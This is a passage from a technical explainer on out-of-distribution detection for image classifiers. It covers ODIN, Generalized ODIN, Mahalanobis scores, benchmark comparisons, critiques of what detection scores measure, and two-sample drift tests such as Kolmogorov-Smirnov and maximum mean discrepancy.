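S(x; T) ≈ 1 / [N − (1/T) Σ_i Δ_i + (1/(2T²)) Σ_i Δ_i²]

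The squared term shrinks faster than the other as T grows, so at a high temperature the score depends almost entirely on the sum of the gaps. At T = 1, it depends mostly on the smallest gap, because exp(−Δ_i) is tiny when Δ_i is large.

Suppose a classifier sorts images into three classes: dog, cat and truck. A photo of a dog gets logits of 10, 7 and 0, because dogs look somewhat like cats and nothing like trucks. An image from none of these classes gets 5, 1.3 and 1.3, because it looks slightly like a dog and equally unlike the other two.

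| | Dog photo | Foreign image |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 10, 7, 0 | 5, 1.3, 1.3 |
| Gaps to the highest logit | 3, 10 | 3.7, 3.7 |
| Sum of gaps | 13 | 7.4 |
| Score at T = 1 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Score at T = 1000 | 0.33478 | 0.33416 |

At T = 1, no threshold can usefully separate the two images. At T = 1000, both scores are close to one third, the value for three equal logits, but the dog's score exceeds one third by about 1.8 times as much as the foreign image's score does. A threshold of 0.3345 accepts the dog and flags the foreign image. The difference between the scores can be small because the threshold only has to fall between them.

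Liang and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. Normal images had larger average gaps than foreign ones. Among images with the same average gap, normal ones also had larger squared gaps, which lower the score, but a high temperature removes most of that disadvantage. Raising the temperature above about 100 brought little further benefit. Liang and colleagues also proved that, without the change to the pixels, the detection error approaches a constant as the temperature goes to infinity.

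### What changing the pixels adds

For a small ε, the log of the score rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tended to be larger for normal images than for foreign ones with the same score, so the same ε tends to raise the scores of normal images more, which separates the two groups further.

For example, if two images both score 0.80 and have gradient sums of 100 and 20 (invented numbers), an ε of 0.0014 raises the first score to about 0.92 and the second to about 0.82. The approximation fails when ε is too large, and large values made detection worse in the experiments.

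The technique reverses a known attack on image classifiers that makes tiny changes to the pixels to lower the score of the correct class. ODIN raises the score of whichever class the network predicts, so it doesn't need the correct label.

### The original results

Liang and colleagues trained DenseNet and Wide ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They used each set's 10,000 test images as normal inputs. The foreign images included TinyImageNet's 10,000 test images, which came from 200 classes and were cropped or shrunk to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels. The table shows the share of foreign images that each method wrongly accepted when the threshold let through 95% of normal images.

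| Network | Normal images | Foreign images | Maximum softmax | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 82.2% | 44.3% |
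| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 95.4% | 0.2% |

The first row is the paper's headline result, and it depends on the network. With a Wide ResNet, ODIN accepted more than five times as many of the same foreign images. The result also depends on how different the foreign images are. A cropped patch often shows only part of an object, while a resized image keeps the whole scene and looks more like a CIFAR photo. When the foreign images came from the other CIFAR set, ODIN helped little or not at all.

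The last row also shows how AUROC can mislead. The maximum softmax probability had a seemingly fair AUROC of 0.82 for telling CIFAR-100 images from noise, but it accepted nearly all the noise at the chosen threshold.

Some of the foreign images were easier to detect than they should have been. *CSI* (2020) reports that faulty resizing left artefacts in the resized datasets released with ODIN, and that simple image statistics can reveal them. When the resizing was corrected for one of these datasets, LSUN, the AUROC of CSI's own detector fell from 0.975 to 0.903. This criticism affects the fall from 82.2% to 44.3%, but not the headline result, which used cropped images.

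### Tuning on foreign images

ODIN requires choosing a temperature T and a value of ε. For each foreign dataset, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images and tried ten values of T from 1 to 1000 and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004. They kept the combination that accepted the fewest of these foreign images, then tested it on the rest of the same dataset. In practice, a user rarely has a sample of the foreign inputs that the system will later receive.

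They defended this by arguing that the choice of tuning set matters little. They tuned the CIFAR-10 DenseNet on one foreign dataset and tested it on the others. Even when tuned on random noise, it wrongly accepted only 4.3% of cropped TinyImageNet. The exception was tuning on cropped LSUN, which raised the share of resized TinyImageNet wrongly accepted from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below the 40.7% for the maximum softmax probability.

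These tests show that one foreign dataset can often stand in for another. They don't show what happens when the user has none. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, tested that case. They fixed T at 1000 and chose ε using normal images only, taking the value that raised those images' total score the most:

ε* = argmax_ε Σ S(x̃), summed over normal validation images

They tried six values of ε and did not need class labels. They also changed the network itself. An ordinary classifier gives the probability of each class on the assumption that the input is normal. By the rule for conditional probability,

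P(class | normal, x) = P(class and normal | x) / P(normal | x)

A foreign image might have a probability of 0.09 of being both normal and a dog, and 0.10 of being normal at all. The quotient is 0.9, which looks like confidence, although both parts are low. Hsu and colleagues therefore built each logit as a quotient of two learned quantities:

f_i(x) = h_i(x) / g(x)

In their most robust version, h_i measures how closely the direction of the image's embedding matches a learned direction for class i. The network computes g, a number between 0 and 1, from the same embedding, so g acts as a temperature that varies with the input. Training uses only normal images and their labels. Either the highest h_i or g can serve as the OOD score. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that h_i and g are not guaranteed to match the two probabilities, but the structure makes it easier for the network to learn something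 similar.

For a DenseNet, the table gives the share of foreign images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal ones. Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned ODIN figures from an earlier paper that used the same type of network. SVHN consists of photos of house numbers.

| Normal images | Foreign images | Maximum softmax | ODIN, tuned on foreign images | ODIN, tuned on normal images | Generalized ODIN |
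|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 52.6% | 7.6% | 48.1% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5% | 13.8% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 77.7% | 57.4% | 40.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1% | 29.4% | 64.7% | 23.0% |

On CIFAR-10, ODIN lost most of its advantage without foreign images to tune on. On CIFAR-100, it did better on one dataset and worse on the other. Generalized ODIN did best in all four comparisons but, unlike ODIN, it requires training a new network. It also reduced accuracy from 77.0% to 75.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 95.2% to 95.0% on CIFAR-10.

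Hsu and colleagues also ran a harder test on larger images. They trained a classifier on photos from 173 classes, then tested how well each method detected photos from other classes and drawings of the same classes. Generalized ODIN had an AUROC of 0.97 for rough drawings but only 0.70 for photos of new classes, where the maximum softmax probability had 0.75. Generalized ODIN was thus much better at detecting a change of style than a new kind of object, which is relevant to the objection that such scores measure the wrong thing.

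### How many flags would be right?

Foreign inputs may be rare in a live system, and then even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. With the headline figures, ODIN accepts 95% of normal images and 4.3% of foreign ones. If a system receives a million images, of which 1,000 are foreign, ODIN flags 49,950 normal images and 957 foreign ones, so 1.9% of its flags are correct.

The maximum softmax probability accepts 34.7% of the foreign images, so it would flag 653 of the 1,000, and 1.3% of all its flags would be correct. ODIN misses far fewer foreign images, but someone checking the flags would hardly notice the improvement. Even a detector that caught every foreign image would be correct in only 2% of its flags, because the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images and every detector therefore raises the same number of false alarms.

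To make half the flags correct while still catching 957 foreign images, the system would have to flag fewer than 0.1% of normal images. A threshold that strict would miss more foreign images, but neither the AUROC nor the 4.3% figure shows how many. The share of correct flags also depends heavily on how common foreign images are. If they made up 10% of the million, ODIN would raise 95,700 correct flags and 45,000 false ones, so 68% would be correct.

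Hendrycks and Gimpel had already warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other, so they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of foreign inputs caught. In one test on news stories, where about 4.5% of the inputs were foreign, the AUROC was 0.92 but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.56.

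Some false alarms are still useful, because a normal image with a low score is more likely to be misclassified. Liang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 test images at a threshold that accepted 80%. The DenseNet classified 98.5% of the accepted images correctly, but only about 82% of the rest. A 5% false alarm rate may be acceptable if the system can easily send flagged images to a slower, more accurate model, but probably not if a person has to examine each one.

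### ODIN on current benchmarks

The original figures are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods under common rules in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They tuned each method on separate validation images whose classes did not appear among the foreign test images, and left out ODIN's resized datasets because of the artefacts. They divided foreign images into "near", which are hard to tell from normal images, and "far", which are easier. The table shows AUROC for four methods. ASH is a newer method that removes many of the network's internal activations and adjusts the rest before computing a score. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes of larger photos.

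| Normal images | Foreign images | Maximum softmax | ODIN | Generalized ODIN | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.829 | 0.891 | 0.753 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.955 | 0.785 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.708 | 0.782 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 0.852 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.957 |

ODIN scored below the maximum softmax probability on every near test and above it on three of the four far tests across OpenOOD's four sets of normal images. Among the 19 methods that work on an already trained ImageNet-1K classifier, it came tenth on near images and tied for ninth on far ones. Zhang and colleagues found no method that did best on every test. Their networks, foreign images and tuning rules all differed from those in the original ODIN paper, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes made ODIN lose its lead.

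The two papers also define "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" differently. For Liang and colleagues, it is the share of foreign images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of normal images. Zhang and colleagues treat foreign images as the positive class, so their figure is the share of normal images flagged when the detector flags 95% of foreign ones. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

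Generalized ODIN still performs well on smaller datasets. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) lists OpenOOD's scores on far images for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class part of ImageNet. The average AUROC across the three was 0.912 for Generalized ODIN, 0.863 for ODIN and 0.862 for the maximum softmax probability. On ImageNet-1K, however, Generalized ODIN did worse than ODIN on both near and far images.

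Whether ODIN outperforms the maximum softmax probability also depends on the network. In the ImageNet tests in *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026), ODIN had a higher AUROC with DenseNet-121 (0.874 against 0.827) and MobileNet-v2 (0.867 against 0.807), but a lower one with EfficientNet-b0 (0.784 against 0.825). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation* (2026) reports a higher score for ODIN (0.926 against 0.874) with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

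Newer methods can be even more sensitive to the choice of network. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that ASH's AUROC on images far from the training data is 0.957 with a ResNet-50, an older design, but 0.516, close to chance, with a vision transformer. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) explains a similar failure in SCALE, a related method that compares the sum of all activations in a late layer with the sum of the largest ones. These activations are never negative in a ResNet, but in many newer networks positive and negative values cancel out, which makes the ratio meaningless.

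Kim and colleagues replaced the activations with their absolute values and added a penalty for activations that count against the predicted class. They tested this score on ten ImageNet networks against 12 others, which no longer included ODIN. Its AUROC averaged 0.858, compared with 0.810 for the maximum softmax probability, which was by then ten years old but still well ahead of SCALE's 0.713. At a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images, even the new method accepted 53% of out-of-distribution ones.

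Detection is harder still when the foreign images come from the same source as the normal ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet's own validation images for labelling mistakes and found 655 that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. They tested 21 detectors, including the maximum softmax probability but not ODIN, on eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the best combination of detector and classifier still accepted 64.4% of the foreign ones. Models that match images to text still accepted at least 51%. These images had misled the people who checked ImageNet's labels, so they are harder than a typical foreign input. But a detector can't succeed on them just by noticing that they came from a different collection.

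## What out-of-distribution scores fail to measure

A user may want a detector to find inputs that come from another distribution, inputs unlike the training data, or inputs that the classifier gets wrong. An input can have any one of these properties without the other two.

ImageNetV2 consists of photos of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, collected about ten years after the originals. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, found that a standard ResNet-50 classified 72.4% of them correctly. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of the original photos also accepted 93.9% of the newer ones. Although ImageNetV2 is a different dataset, a typical photo from it is therefore neither unusual by this score nor misclassified.

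An out-of-distribution score can rate an image as unusual even when the classifier labels it correctly. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) zoomed in on an ImageNet photo of an ostrich, and the classifier's confidence stayed at 98%. But ViM, a score that combines logits with internal activations, rated the original as more normal than over 99% of a set of out-of-distribution images, and the zoomed version as more normal than only 61.6% of them. The zoom was artificial, but a photographer standing closer would have taken much the same picture.

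In the third case, the classifier at the clinic from the first section misclassifies every healthy patient with a rash, even though such patients make up 8% of the reference patients.

### New classes and new appearances

Researchers usually divide out-of-distribution inputs into those with semantic shift, which belong to classes absent from the training data, and those with covariate shift, which belong to known classes but look different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the first with a bicycle shown to a classifier that has no bicycle class, and the second with familiar objects at night. A classifier always mislabels an input from a new class because the correct label is not among its options, but it may well recognise a car at night.

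According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most detectors are meant to find new classes. Tests of these detectors often combine new classes with a change in appearance, because the out-of-distribution images show new objects and also come from a different dataset. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that detectors have mostly relied on the change in appearance, which even a simple model of low-level image statistics can detect almost perfectly.

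Yang and colleagues built the ImageNet-OOD dataset to separate changes in content from changes in style. It contains 31,807 images from 637 new classes, which they picked by hand from the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from. The images therefore differ from ImageNet's in content but hardly in style. Averaged over 13 networks, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.798, and none of eight other scores beat it by more than 0.009.

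They then tested whether the scores could distinguish these new objects from known objects in unfamiliar styles. The AUROC was 0.480 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.359 for ViM. Both are below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means both methods tended to score the known objects as more out-of-distribution than the new ones.

Yang and colleagues also applied the detectors to five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no reference data, so the detectors should have had no basis for rating one image as more foreign than another. Yet they rated blurred photos as foreign and noisy ones as normal. These scores therefore depend partly on something other than what a network has learned.

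### The Mahalanobis distance

Softmax scores and ODIN use a classifier's logits, while feature-based scores use its embedding of the input, usually the activations in the last layer before the logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the best-known feature-based score, which measures how far the embedding lies from the nearest class.

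Let z_i be the embedding of training example i, y_i its label, N_k the number of examples in class k and N the total number. As *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) sets out, the method first computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix C for all classes:

μ_k = (1/N_k) Σ_{i: y_i = k} z_i

C = (1/N) Σ_k Σ_{i: y_i = k} (z_i − μ_k)(z_i − μ_k)ᵀ

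The score of a new input with embedding z is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean:

D(z) = min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The detector flags the input if D exceeds a threshold. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal embeddings vary little. Suppose embeddings have two independent components, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 around the class mean. An input 2 units from the mean along the first component scores 2²/2² = 1, which is ordinary. At the same distance along the second component, the score is 2²/0.5² = 16.

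In the 2018 paper, Mahalanobis distance worked better than Euclidean distance or the maximum softmax probability at detecting TinyImageNet images when CIFAR-10 images were the normal ones. Later results are mixed. On ImageNet-OOD, the distance had an AUROC of only 0.648. But when Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on mislabelled ImageNet photos, newer variants of the Mahalanobis score came first for six of the eight classifiers, by small margins.

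### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no score computed from an ordinary classifier can solve the problem of detecting inputs from another distribution. A feature-based score measures how unusual an input's embedding is, and a logit-based score measures how unsure the classifier is about which of its classes to choose. Neither measures whether the input came from another distribution. The scores work at all because such inputs often have unusual embeddings or leave the classifier unsure, but nothing in the classifier's training ensures this.

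Their first premise is that a classifier learns only what helps it tell its own classes apart. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. The embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. Dogs and cats are easy to tell apart, but the training task didn't require the network to learn the difference.

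*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) makes a similar argument about classifiers trained on a single type of image. If every training image is an X-ray, recognising an X-ray doesn't help with diagnosis. The paper proves that a classifier that keeps only the information needed for diagnosis will discard the features that identify an image as an X-ray, and so cannot distinguish a holiday photo from an X-ray. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that training a network to cluster each class more tightly made detection worse, although tighter clusters might seem to leave more room for foreign inputs to stand out.

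Li and colleagues tested how much information the embeddings contain by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on embeddings from four networks trained on ImageNet. The oracle had an unfair advantage because its training data included both normal and foreign images. It still could not fully separate new images of the two kinds when the foreign ones were difficult. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. The practical detectors they tested did consistently worse than the oracle.

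The second premise explains much of that gap. Even if an embedding contains the relevant information, that information may lie in only a few of several hundred directions, and differences in the others add noise to the distance. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the combined normal and foreign embeddings, kept the number of them (32, 64, 128 or 256) that worked best, and recomputed the Mahalanobis score. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For vision transformers, this closed almost the whole gap to the oracle.

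A user could not do this in practice, because choosing the directions requires examples of the foreign inputs. Directions that suited one foreign dataset also did not suit others. For one vision transformer, keeping only the 32 directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting photos of textures and of plants and animals. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only normal data, but they brought little or no improvement with vision transformers.

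### Two ways in which label uncertainty misleads

Logit-based scores reflect how confident a classifier is in its label. A classifier can be unsure how to label an in-distribution input, and it can also be confident in a wrong label.

Many ImageNet photos show several objects but have only one official label. A photo of a desk might show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, and a good classifier should divide its probability among them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find normal photos with more than one correct label. The logit-based scores separated these photos from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

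A small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Larger networks made similar mistakes. Logit-based scores for networks trained on ImageNet hardly distinguished photos of striped textures from in-distribution images. Across 14 networks and three out-of-distribution datasets, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted an average of 66.5% of out-of-distribution images.

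Li and colleagues also tested a language model that classifies sentence pairs by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A threshold that accepted 95% of normal pairs also accepted at least 95% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, so at that threshold the scores were no better than guessing. But SNLI uses the same three labels, and the model may label many of its pairs correctly. Whether accepting those pairs is a mistake depends on what the detector is for.

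### Remedies that Li and colleagues tested

Hybrid scores combine logits with embeddings and are meant to detect inputs that one of the two would miss. Li and colleagues added the normalised Mahalanobis and softmax scores. For some networks, the sum outperformed either score alone when the out-of-distribution images were textures, but it had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on photos of plants and animals. When a dog's embedding resembles a cat's, its logits do too, because the network computes the logits from the embedding.

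Outlier exposure adds foreign images to the training data and trains the classifier to be uncertain about them. The loss is

L = average CE(f(x), y) over normal images + α · average CE(f(x′), uniform) over outliers

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, "uniform" means equal probability for every class, and α sets the weight of the second term. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, this improved the detection of most sets of new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photos used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes with a changed appearance. The classifier had learned to be unsure about many images that it could otherwise have recognised. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that users can rarely find outliers that fully represent what a system will meet, which is why the method relies on large and varied substitutes.

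Ensembles consist of several networks trained on the same task. Their total uncertainty has two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the single networks + disagreement between them

If one network is 99% sure of "cat" and another is 99% sure of "dog", both are confident but they disagree strongly. This disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to settle which network is right. Many researchers regard epistemic uncertainty as the proper basis for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, still states that OOD detection requires an accurate measure of it.

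Li and colleagues object that training on additional normal data would make the disagreement between models vanish, even though foreign inputs would still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian method that represents many possible versions of a network's last layer. As they added training data, the versions grew more alike, and detection worsened until it was nearly as poor as with a single ordinary model. But the experiment varied only the last layer. Whole networks that agree on every normal image can still disagree on foreign ones, so detection with a full ensemble may not worsen in the same way.

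Adding a class for "anything else" would at least give the classifier the same task as the detector. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The method works when the user can collect examples similar to the out-of-distribution inputs that will arrive later. It may fail in settings such as autonomous driving, where the next unexpected input may resemble none of the earlier ones.

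Larger models helped. The maximum softmax probability accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50, but 56.2% with a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. Even for that transformer, the oracle's AUROC stayed below 0.95, and the best practical score was well below the oracle. Some networks improved suddenly because their pretraining data included the collection that ImageNet-OOD's images come from, so it already contained the supposedly new classes.

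*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) used a second model, called a teacher, to guide the training of classifiers that handle a single type of image. With a ResNet-50, this cut the Mahalanobis score's false positive rate from 25.6% to 13.9% for images from other domains. The paper describes detecting new classes within the same domain as "largely unsolved".

### Why a good density model can be a poor detector

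Generative models seem to offer a way around the classifier, because they can estimate p(x | normal), how probable an input is among normal data. Bayes' rule shows why this is not enough:

P(foreign | x) / P(normal | x) = [p(x | foreign) / p(x | normal)] · [P(foreign) / P(normal)]

A density model supplies only one of the quantities on the right. Li and colleagues illustrate the consequence with single numbers instead of images. Normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal values gives −2 and 2 the same suspicion score, although foreign values are almost never as low as −2, and its AUROC is 0.855. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the normal data very poorly, but the AUROC rises to 0.921 because larger numbers now get higher suspicion scores, which is the best possible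 ranking.

Li and colleagues found something similar with real images. The Mahalanobis score corresponds to a density model with one bell-shaped cluster of embeddings per class. They gradually replaced the model's covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. The model fitted normal ImageNet embeddings less and less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. The 2018 paper had found that Euclidean distance did worse than Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10. The best weight for each direction in the embedding space evidently depends on the normal and foreign images involved.

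Models that generate whole images were no more dependable. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet was fairly good at detecting photos of plants and animals as out-of-distribution but failed badly on textures. It often reconstructed textures accurately from noisy versions, even though it had never trained on them.

In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik argue for a different use of density models, taking the ratio of two likelihoods, as a principled basis for detection and not just a patch for a failed method. The formula above supports them, but the ratio requires an estimate of p(x | foreign). A user who doesn't know what the foreign inputs will look like has to guess, as with outlier exposure.

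### Judging a detector by the errors it catches

Some of the poor results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that labeled one class as out-of-distribution even though the classifier had been trained on it. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, and it measured a similar gap between practical detectors and an oracle on a different set of tests.

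Averly and Chao propose that a detector should flag whatever the deployed model misclassifies, regardless of where the input came from. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with a CLIP model on ImageNet-R, which shows known objects in other styles. The ResNet classified 36.2% of these images correctly, and a detector using its maximum softmax probability accepted 71.6% of them. CLIP classified 60.6% correctly, and its detector accepted 92.3%. CLIP's detector would score much worse on a test that counts every accepted ImageNet-R image as a mistake, even though CLIP classified far more of the images correctly.

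The high acceptance rate is still a problem. If CLIP's detector accepts 92.3% of the images and CLIP classifies 60.6% of all the images correctly, then at least 31.7% are both accepted and misclassified.

Which detectors score best also depends on what they are meant to detect. The table shows AUROC from the tests by Yang and colleagues, averaged over 13 networks. OpenImage-O is an older dataset, from a different source, of classes the networks weren't trained on. In the last column, the detector must separate correctly classified ImageNet photos from misclassified ones and from all of ImageNet-OOD.

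| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.810 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.659 |

The newer scores lead on OpenImage-O but not on ImageNet-OOD, and they fall behind when the target is errors. Yang and colleagues traced the difference between the first two rows to misclassified ImageNet photos. The maximum logit scores these photos as more normal than the maximum softmax probability does, which helps when the aim is to accept every normal image but hurts when it is to catch mistakes. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did worse at detecting failures.

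Changing the target from unusual inputs to classifier errors only partly answers the objection about label uncertainty. A classifier that is uncertain about a photo of a crowded desk is more likely to mislabel it, so a warning is reasonable even though the photo is normal. But when the classifier confidently labels a dog as a truck, the softmax score misses a case that should be flagged under either definition.

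One response is to use separate scores to detect out-of-distribution inputs and likely misclassifications. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a prediction only if one score rates the input as normal and the maximum softmax probability is high enough. They measured the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over different levels of strictness, and counted every accepted out-of-distribution image as an error. For an ImageNet classifier, adding the Mahalanobis score reduced this rate from 0.098 to 0.077 when the out-of-distribution images were very different from the normal ones, but only from 0.241 to 0.226 when they were similar.

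These figures are optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds for the test data, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. In a more realistic test, the researchers set the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution images, then applied them to handwritten digits. On a measure that combines precision and recall for correct, accepted predictions, the two scores reached 0.260 together, compared with 0.249 and 0.244 separately.

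The right detection target depends on the user. A biologist looking for species missing from a classifier's training data wants photos of new animals, not blurred photos of known ones. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) focuses on cases where a self-driving car's vision system misses a pedestrian, which can happen on an ordinary street.

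## Comparing batches of data with two-sample tests

Out-of-distribution scores are computed for one input at a time, so they miss changes in which ordinary inputs arrive in different proportions. Suppose a model classifies handwritten digits, all ten equally common, and one day the zeros stop arriving. Every remaining digit is normal, so scoring them individually would not reveal the change. But a batch of 100 digits would contain no zeros by chance only about once in 38,000 batches (0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003). A batch of ten would contain none 35% of the time, so their absence would be weak evidence of a change.

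Two-sample tests turn this reasoning into a general procedure by estimating how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between a batch and the reference data.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the usual steps. The tester chooses a significance level α, often 0.05, then computes a test statistic, a number that tends to be larger when the samples differ more. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below α, the tester rejects the null hypothesis, and a monitoring system would raise an alarm.

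The 0.00003 and 0.35 above are p-values. A p-value of 0.35 means that if nothing had changed, the data would look at least this unusual 35% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 35% chance that nothing has changed.

The significance level limits the false alarm rate of a single test, but a system that tests every day will accumulate false alarms. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference. It rises with the size of the difference and the number of samples.

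No test has high power against every possible change. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) shows this with a construction that works for any sample size. For example, if 10,000 cases are drawn from the old distribution and all new data are random picks from those cases, the new distribution is very different because it can produce only 10,000 distinct cases. But a batch of 100 picks will usually contain no repeats, and it then looks exactly like 100 fresh cases from the old distribution. A tester therefore has to decide which kinds of change matter and choose a test sensitive to them.

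### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each feature

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single number, such as patients' ages. Let F(x) be the share of a sample with values of at most x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' curves:

D = max_x |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If 30% of the old patients and 45% of the new ones are 50 or younger, D is at least 0.15. With 100 patients in each sample, D has to exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the 0.05 level. For large samples, this threshold doesn't depend on the feature's distribution, as long as the feature is continuous.

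Most inputs have many features, and testing each one separately increases the chance of a false alarm. Testing each of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits at a significance level of 0.05 would produce about 39 false alarms per batch. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a batch triggers an alarm only if its smallest p-value is below 0.05/784, or about 0.00006. This keeps the overall false alarm rate below 5% but reduces power. With 100 images in each sample, the gap in at least one pixel now has to exceed about 0.32 to trigger an alarm.

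Testing features separately also misses changes in how they occur together, as Hinder and colleagues point out. Suppose the clinic from the first section also records fever. At first, 20% of patients have both a rash and a fever, and the rest have neither. Later, 20% have only a rash and another 20% only a fever. Each symptom is as common as before, so a KS test on each feature would detect no change.

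### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs. It needs a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. If x and x′ are independent draws from the old distribution and y and y′ from the new one, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

where E is the average over all such draws. The result is zero if an old and a new input are, on average, as similar as two inputs from the same period. In practice, the tester averages over pairs in the two samples.

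For the clinic, the kernel can be 1 if two patients have the same symptoms and 0 otherwise. Before the change in symptoms, two patients match with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Afterwards, they match with probability 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.44. A patient from before the change and one from after match only if neither has symptoms, which has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.16, which reflects the change that the KS tests could not detect.

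To find the p-value, the tester pools the two samples, splits them at random many times and recomputes the statistic for each split. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits whose statistic is at least as large as the original.

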